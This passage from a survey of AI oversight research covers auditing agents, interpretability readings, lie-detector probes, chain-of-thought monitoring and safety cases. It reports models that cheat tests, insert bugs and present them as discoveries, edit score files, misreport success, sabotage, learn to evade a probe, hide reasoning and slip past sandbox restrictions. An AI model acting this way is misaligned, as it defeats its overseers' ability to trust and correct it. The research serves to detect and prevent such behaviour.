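More information can make an investigator less successful if it uses the information poorly. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The investigating agent was given sparse features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. In another case, features related to AI regulation helped the agent find a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation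 oracles and in 15 with one of the methods that didn't use internals.

Internal tools also need the right input. One target gave uniformly positive feedback, but only to Anthropic's researchers. The features, logit lens and oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, and none of them helped the investigator find this behaviour. A helper model then had the target write users' messages, and the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. With these messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions.

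*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that activation oracles have not yet given auditing agents clear gains. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that an auditor without internal tools did better the more readily a model stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A benchmark full of models that readily state their biases will therefore make chat look more effective than it would be against a model that does not. But the investigator in AuditBench was also a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same readings.

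### Assessments before release

Developers have begun to use these methods on models they are about to release. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. An AI investigator that used interpretability tools among other methods found some notable behaviours, but the detailed findings in the published assessment came from a different agent, which only held conversations with the model.

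The system card published with Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case in which an auditing agent let the model search for anything it liked, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention these results and instead reported invented research progress. The conversation alone does not show why. The model might have overlooked the results or hidden bad news about its developer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the invented results and found "fake", "injection" and "fraud". They conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection.

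They also examined episodes from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began the insertion. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, while the lens showed "manipulation". The transcripts are enough to establish what the model did, but the internals give evidence about whether it represented its action as deceptive, and so whether an auditor should treat the action as a mistake.

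Such readings still need interpretation, because the lens shows only a word. The researchers take "fake" to mean that the scenario was artificial in the blackmail test, that someone else's data were false in the search results, and that the model's own work was fabricated during the insertion of the bug. These interpretations are sensible in context.

Anthropic has also tested how reliable its audits are. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed just one saboteur, because the clear evidence was in only a few conversations.

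This audit examined the models' behaviour rather than their internals. The company has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage it. Treutlein and colleagues support that claim for models that don't try to hide, since they did not train their saboteurs to conceal anything. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be harder to audit, and reading its internals, as in the blackmail test, could change the conclusion.

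### Whether malign failures leave traces in training

Christiano's 2018 essay gives a reason to hope that overseers can find such failures without understanding a whole network. A malign failure requires competence, so it must use parts of the network that also ran during training, while the system was behaving acceptably. Overseers could therefore study the network on training data instead of trying to imagine every possible input.

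He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and remove those who refuse. After a few generations, the humans appear to be faithful problem-solvers in every test. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

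Rohin Shah at first thought the argument assumed that a system could not behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano replied that a system could, and that he was only making a claim about where that intelligence comes from.

The blackmail test fits the argument well. Sonnet 4.5 behaved acceptably in all 180 ordinary runs, but its activations in those runs already represented the scenario as a test, and some of the acceptable behaviour depended on that representation. The feature in the reward-model experiment also fits, because it was active on training documents as well as during the misbehaviour.

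Other results show that an investigator could easily look at the wrong part of the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and deny doing so, but to act normally with users of a free version. With 2% false alarms, a probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. The team suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. The model that scored 63% had learned to underperform at mathematics, and its score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

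None of these planted faults tests the hardest part of the argument, because the researchers trained the models on the bad behaviour or on descriptions of it. The system that misbehaves only on seeing the factors of a 600-digit number is a harder case. It has to check every input for the factors, so the check runs throughout training. But once the check succeeds, the system could do harm using planning and persuasion skills it learned for ordinary work. An investigator would see those skills in legitimate use, alongside a puzzling calculation that always returns "no". Christiano's argument implies that there is something for the investigator to see, but it doesn't show that they would recognise it.

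Current tools might also miss the relevant mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become so practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, much as the model can choose an adjective without representing the word. Christiano himself calls the argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

Shah doubted that transparency could give any guarantee, since the tools might miss some failures, but he thought it worth having as additional safety. Auditing results so far support his doubt. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and even with the most successful tool the investigator missed it in 42% of runs. If the same investigator found nothing in a new model, that model could still have a hidden behaviour.

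## What happens when a system is trained against its overseer

Developers who can recognise a bad behaviour usually want to train it away. But the reward model that scores a language model's replies during training is itself a neural network with its own adversarial examples, which are bad replies that get high scores.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of replies. The language model then writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This amounts to a score-based attack on the reward model. It doesn't require the reward model's weights or any intention to deceive, because training favours any reply that scores well, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

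Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest score, and the reward model judges every other reply correctly. If a program writes 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a bad one 63% of the time. With 5,000 replies, it will do so 99% of the time. A reward model that is right about 99.9% of randomly chosen replies can therefore be wrong about nearly all the replies that a long search selects.

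### Proposals that depend on a robust overseer

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives FAR.AI's subjective ratings of how exposed several alignment proposals are to this problem. In each proposal, developers use a second learned system, the helper, to train or check a main system.

| Proposal | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
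|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two proposals carry the most risk because training maximises the helper's score. Debate is meant to stop a system from tricking a person, but it doesn't protect against an output that fools both the person and the AI systems assisting them. Imitation only rewards matching the demonstrations, which leaves little to exploit, but it reaches roughly human performance at best. In amplification by imitation, a model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid asking the copies questions that would make them fail, but one bad answer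 could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. Given these odds, it was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helper is vulnerable.

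### Reward overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised replies against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

For the method that writes n replies and keeps the best, they found that the true score changes by about

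d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the replies from the original model's. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, when the program picks the best of about 150 replies. At d = 4, or about 24 million replies, the true score is back where it started, although the small model's score is higher than ever.

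Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that a cautious combination of several reward models nearly eliminated it for this selection method. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that such combinations help but do not eliminate the problem, because reward models often share errors. Adversarial examples for image classifiers similarly transfer between networks.

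### Watching or training

A developer can use a deception detector only to raise alarms, or can also use its results in training. If training never uses the results, it does not directly favour replies that the detector misjudges. If training does use them and the detector later finds no deception, the model may have become honest or may have learned to deceive in ways the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which models trained directly against a monitor learned to satisfy it while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

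Even a detector used only to raise alarms affects the outcome if developers respond by, for example, stopping a training run, changing its settings or discarding the model. Christiano warned that repeated selection of this kind may remove the failures people can understand and leave the others.

Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 90 produce a model with a fault the inspection reveals, 9 produce one with a hidden fault, and 1 produces a sound model. A developer who retrains until a model passes will end up with a hidden fault 90% of the time. If instead 50 runs produce sound models, 45 produce models with visible faults and 5 produce models with hidden ones, the figure is 9%. The inspection catches about nine in ten faulty models in both cases. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often training produces a sound model, and a long series of failures before the pass makes a hidden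 fault more likely.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a compromise in which the detector helps to label the training data but never supplies the reward directly. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie they do not recognise to the truth, while expensive labellers prefer the truth. The detector, a probe trained on a small labelled sample, flags suspicious replies, which go to an expensive labeller. The labels train a reward model, which then trains the language model.

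The labels reflect a value of 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a lie it flags. If the probe flags a share t of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe scores an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, so telling the truth scores higher when t is above one third. But a model that tells only the lies the probe misses scores 2 on each one, so it still has an incentive to deceive.

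Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations where a lie contradicts facts stated earlier, and compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model learns from scores on replies it writes itself. In DPO, it learns from a fixed set of paired replies.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
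| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | about 80% | 15% |

With the weaker probe, indiscriminate lying would have earned only about 0.3, far less than honesty, so the GRPO model must have learned which lies the probe missed. Almost all its replies scored below the probe's threshold, so a developer who checked the model with the same probe and threshold would have found almost nothing wrong. DPO probably did better because a model that never tries out its own replies has less chance to find the probe's errors.

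A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also mattered. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave recommend probes that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor not used for labelling.

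Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether larger models would make this worse, because a better reward model also learns more accurately which lies the cheap labellers reward. They repeated the GRPO-style experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a closely related algorithm and holding the distance from the starting model constant. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Lies counted as undetected if they scored below a fixed, very high cut-off of 0.999, so these figures include some that the probe would have flagged during labelling.

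The improvement with size comes only partly from the probe. The larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point. In most of the team's experiments, this initial honesty affected the result about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. The result may not hold for training that changes a model much more, or for a model that starts out deceptive.

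The method also depends on training the probe on the right data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the share of honest replies that different probes flagged when each caught 90% of the lies. A probe trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest replies from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, another family of models. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At the higher rates, the expensive labellers would have to review about half of all honest replies, so the method would save little. Developers can avoid this review by rejecting every flagged reply, which worked about as well in the team's tests.

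All these lies contradict something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could catch them too. The experiments also left out models that reason in writing before they answer.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Such models produce a *chain of thought*, a working text that they write before they answer or act. Overseers use it more than any other source of information. OpenAI, for instance, monitors the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

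A model's actions alone are often enough to expose highly destructive behavior, but they reveal much less about its intentions, such as whether it did badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a monitor had to work out, for example, whether a hint had changed a model's answer or whether a model had cheated on a programming task. Monitors that could see the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and outputs, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

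A model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Several developers do not base rewards on a model's chain of thought, so that it remains a useful source of information. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. If training also rewards the result of cheating, it favours hiding the plan. These developers can still penalise cheating that a monitor finds, but repeatedly using the monitor's verdicts in training brings back some of the same pressure to hide plans.

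Avoiding direct training pressure on a model's reasoning is not enough to ensure that the reasoning reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training. Yet in September 2026 it reported that Astra's reasoning revealed less about the model's misbehaviour than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained in two of the tests. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that read everything generally did worse.

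Two other changes may matter more in the long run. Astra can solve much harder problems without writing down its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes about half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Astra can also control what its written reasoning looks like. It followed researchers' instructions about the style or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of cases with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Six months before, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring.

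Astra sometimes avoided detection when told to, but it apparently could not hide the long reasoning that harder tasks required. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. The company says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

The trend looks likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better initial training on text and some architecture changes to more reasoning without written steps. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Some of these changes also make models more capable, and the team expects monitoring to become harder as models advance. AISI's *How AI systems are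 becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

More text does not always help the overseer. Exame reports an AISI test in which one OpenAI model checked records of Astra's violations in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. The published account does not give the number of records or explain the result. Plausible reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, which would make the reasoning a source of adversarial examples for the overseer.

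Developers may be able to train for informative reasoning without training against a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that has high *mutual information* with the model's output, meaning it greatly reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. The reward needs no labels or monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less informative. But reasoning that perfectly predicts an action can still give a false motive for it.

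### Relaxed adversarial training

A monitor cannot judge behaviour on inputs that never occur in training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) develops Christiano's proposal for such inputs. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs or internal states, and an overseer estimates how likely the system is to behave unacceptably if the description applies.

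Call the description D. The training penalty is

P(D applies in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that D applies).

For the system that misbehaves only when shown the factors of a 600-digit number, D could be "the input contains the factors". If the overseer thinks that one input in a million will contain them and that the system would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.0000009. Training can change the system to reduce this penalty.

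The first factor in the formula is there because an adversary could always describe "situations in which this system causes a disaster", for which the second factor is 1 however safe the system is. For a safe system, such situations almost never arise, so the first factor makes the penalty negligible. Christiano's original version instead restricted which descriptions the adversary could use.

The overseer cannot run the system on a description, so it has to estimate the second factor from the system's internal computation. Transparency tools might reveal which part of the network checks for the factors and what a positive result would activate. Without them, the overseer would have no reason to give this description a higher probability of failure than any other.

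Hubinger sets out what the overseer and the adversary must achieve. The risk must actually be low whenever the overseer considers it low. When the risk is high, there must be a description that would convince the overseer of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Training must also be able to find a system that the overseer can confidently call safe.

The proposal builds the overseer by amplifying the system under training, so that it knows about any condition the system can check for. But a system with bad aims could corrupt its own oversight, so Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an earlier version that developers already trust. If a problem appears later, the overseer can find where it began by repeatedly halving the range of saved versions, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 versions. Developers can then retrain from just before that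 point.

Training a network to lower the overseer's estimate is still training against an overseer, because the penalty falls both when the network becomes safer and when its dangerous part becomes harder for the transparency tools to recognise. The method therefore needs tools that stay accurate under this pressure, including when the system is trying to mislead them.

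## Judging a claim that a system is safe in the worst case

Developers still have to decide whether attack results, proofs and readings of a model's internals justify using the system. Engineers in other safety-critical industries justify such decisions with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

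A safety case divides a claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and supports each smaller claim with evidence. A *defeater* is anything that would break a link in this argument. For example, a successful attack shows that a claim is false. If testers discover that their grader mislabelled replies, the claim may still be true, but their evidence no longer supports it.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer its customers' emails. It claims that, in a year of use, the agent will not send one customer's records to anyone else. The argument might look like this:

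| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Emails can go only to approved addresses | A proof about the program that sends them | The agent has another route to the internet, such as a search tool |
| Outsiders cannot trick the agent into sending records to the wrong approved address | Skilled attackers failed in 500 hours of attempts | A new attack, designed for this agent, succeeds |
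| If the agent tries to send them anyway, a monitor stops the email | The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted leaks | Real leaks look different from the planted ones |

The monitor backs up the agent's own resistance to trickery. But it reads only emails, so nothing in this safety case would stop a leak through the search tool. Such gaps occur in practice. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September 2026 and queried a public chatbot.

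### Questions for a reviewer

When attackers report finding no failures, a reviewer should ask what access they had, how long they worked, who judged their attempts, and whether they designed attacks specifically for this defence. The reviewer should also ask the attackers to run the same attack on the system without the defence, as a control. If the attack fails there too, it was too weak to test the defence.

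The attacks used in testing also have to resemble those the system will face. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, warns that many tests use narrow, artificial threats, such as small changes in pixel values.

One reproducible failure disproves a claim that a system has no failures. If the attackers' success rate was still rising when they ran out of time, that is an earlier warning. If the testers drew n inputs independently at random and saw no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n.

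To judge a proof, the reviewer needs to know exactly which inputs, property and version of the network it covers, and should compare these with the system that will run. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it is about the system in question. The reviewer should also have a separate program check the proof, because verifiers have bugs.

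If someone later finds a failing input inside the set the proof covers, either the proof is wrong or the running software differs from the network that was verified. If the failing input lies outside that set, the proof may be correct and the specification too narrow, in which case fixing the verifier would not help.

Oversight results are harder to check, because nobody has a list of right answers to compare with a monitor's verdicts while a system is in use. The reviewer should ask:

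- What did the system know that the overseer could not see?
- Did anyone test the overseer on failures like the ones the developers fear?
- Did the developers use its verdicts to train the system, or to choose between versions of it?

The clearest sign of failure is an incident discovered by other means, such as a server log, after the overseer approved the action. Another is steady improvement in the overseer's reports when a separate monitor never used in training shows none. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report on advanced internal models at AI companies. Unnamed sources told Axios that some of these models showed signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If that is right, approval by those monitors is poor evidence of safety, but anonymous accounts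 don't establish how often this happened.

### Combining checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures, and any one of them can stop a failure it detects. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of failures get past all three. If they all miss the same failures, 10% still get through, the same as with one check.

A small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of combining checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are fully independent, 0.1% of failures get past all three. If 1% of failures get past every check and the other misses are independent, the total rises to about 1.07%, nearly 11 times as high. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 1%.

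A chain of checks can miss more failures than any single check in it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries then go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The later stages reduce false alarms, but they cannot recover failures that the first stage missed. If each of three stages misses 10% of the failures that reach it, the chain misses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of all failures.

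To measure whether checks fail independently, testers need to run every check on the same set of known failures. If three checks each miss 10% of 1,000 failures and their errors are independent, any two will share about 10 misses and all three will share about one. If two of them share 60 misses, their errors are clearly related.

Comparing pairs is not enough, however. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 failures, all three checks miss the same 10, and each check also misses 90 that the other two catch. Every check misses 100 failures and every pair jointly misses 10, as would be expected if the checks were independent. But all three jointly miss 10 failures, when independent checks would be expected to miss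 only one.

By the 3/n rule, the test also needs about 3,000 known failures to support a joint miss rate of at most 0.1%, and at least one of the three checks must catch each of them. These failures have to resemble the ones that will occur in use. A result for accidental failures does not carry over to deliberate ones, because an attacker will look for inputs that defeat every check at once.

Developers can make shared errors less likely by using different training data, teams and sources of information for each check. For example, one check might use a model's activations while another uses only the files an agent has changed. These differences give developers reason to hope that the checks will fail independently, but testers still have to measure whether they do.

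OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, intended to prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert when one of them fails. The company says its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) for containment. It depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. These layers work in different ways, but a single cause can still make more than one of them fail. For example, a model that is good at finding software weaknesses might break out of its sandbox and then disable the monitor.

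### When AI systems produce the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute see a similar problem in plans to automate alignment research. In such a plan, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. The team argue that these assessments could be badly overconfident even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

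One of their examples is a set of ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this shared assumption can matter. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming. An honest agent would pass all ten papers' tests, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, a schemer would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so the reviewer should lower the probability to about 0.1%.

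Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a schemer would pass every test. A schemer would then pass all ten tests about 20% of the time, so the reviewer should still put the probability of scheming at about 17%. Every paper could have reported its results accurately, and the only mistake would be in how someone combined them.

Such mistakes may be more likely with AI agents, because the agents share weights and training data. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to read. If an agent picks out a few for people to read, they have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

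Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors within individual papers too. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those errors are relatively easy to catch, but a wrong conclusion about what an experiment implies for a future model is much harder to spot.

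In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this kind of judgement. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over, but would have trouble confirming that it had. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Existing methods for doing this, such as debate, assume that the parts fit together simply, like the steps of a deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that depend on one another. The researchers suggest testing agents on forecasts of correlated events. They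 also propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with an agent's help.

The team makes an argument but does not measure how often automated research goes wrong. They acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and make hidden errors. Much depends on whether AI assistance helps reviewers find errors faster than training agents to win approval teaches them to produce errors that reviewers miss.

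### Proofs about the physical world

A proof about a neural network covers only its outputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to these effects using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

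Suppose a controller heats a tank of water that must never exceed 90 °C. It reads the temperature once a minute and switches the heater off at 85 °C or above. In the world model, the heater warms the water by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the water never gets warmer while the heater is off. If a reading is just below 85 °C, the heater stays on for another minute and the water reaches at most 87 °C. If the next reading is 85 °C or above, the controller switches the heater off, so the water stays below 90 °C. But the proof depends on the switch working. If the switch sticks, the heater will stay on and the water will keep getting hotter.

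Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough for proofs of this kind to give strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most. Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as its assumptions are cautious. The proof about the tank holds for any heating rate up to 5 degrees a minute, so the engineers don't need to know the exact rate.

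A guarantee can also allow for uncertainty. Ammann's plan includes specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and models that can represent uncertainty even when nobody knows the probabilities. It includes monitoring during use to check whether observations still fit the model. In the tank, a monitor could cut the power if the water got warmer while the heater was supposed to be off.

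These answers work well for the tank because few things can go wrong and a thermometer reveals most of them in time. They are less convincing for a system that designs medicines. A cautious model of the human body would have to allow for so many reactions that the verifier might never approve a new drug. A less cautious model could omit a harmful reaction, and patients might already have taken the drug by the time a monitor detected it. The approach therefore looks most promising where people understand the system's surroundings well and have time to intervene.

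Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme's original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

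The programme has since changed direction, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. It now has £59 million and concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. ARIA moved £18 million to these tools from a plan to train specialised AI systems. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical applications, though the first-round projects will finish as planned. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027.

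ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Neither reason concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, so the change does not confirm Dickson's objection. But it moves the programme towards software and hardware. Engineers can describe the intended behaviour of these systems far more exactly than they can describe a human body or a society, so the cybersecurity projects could succeed without settling the dispute.

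Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust in a proof will depend mostly on its specification and assumptions. In the tank example, likewise, a program can check the arithmetic, but someone who knows the heater has to decide whether it could ever warm the water by more than 5 degrees a minute.

### Aircraft and AI training runs

AI safety is often compared with safety in commercial aviation. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, observes that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

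In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for learned components. Their test case was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers can require, for example, that small sensor errors change the estimate only slightly and that signs of greater wear never increase it.

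EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation. *Science of Safe AI* notes that certification still needs new methods for systems that closely combine perception and control, such as an autopilot guided by camera images. Engineers would find it much harder to specify what the images show than to specify how bearing wear should affect an estimate.

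AI companies have only recently begun to adopt safety cases for training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

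The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn describes the procedure in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team write a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for weaknesses and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team have to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
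4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company starts its plan for pausing all affected runs.

The dissenting report is an organised search for defeaters. The plan for pausing affected runs matters because the model changes throughout training, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's, whereas a bearing-life network can stay fixed once engineers have verified it. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend using intermediate versions of the model to attack its own containment, which partly makes up for the lack of a fixed model to verify.

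By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. That month it also proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability, with the first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It suggested *perplexity* as one of the shared measures. Perplexity is low when a model predicts the next piece of text well. For example, a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity measures capability rather than safety, so developers would still have to agree how good monitoring must be at each level of capability.

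The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, which can leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, argues that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game them will find a way. For instance, a dissenting report is of little use if its author expects to suffer for writing a persuasive one.

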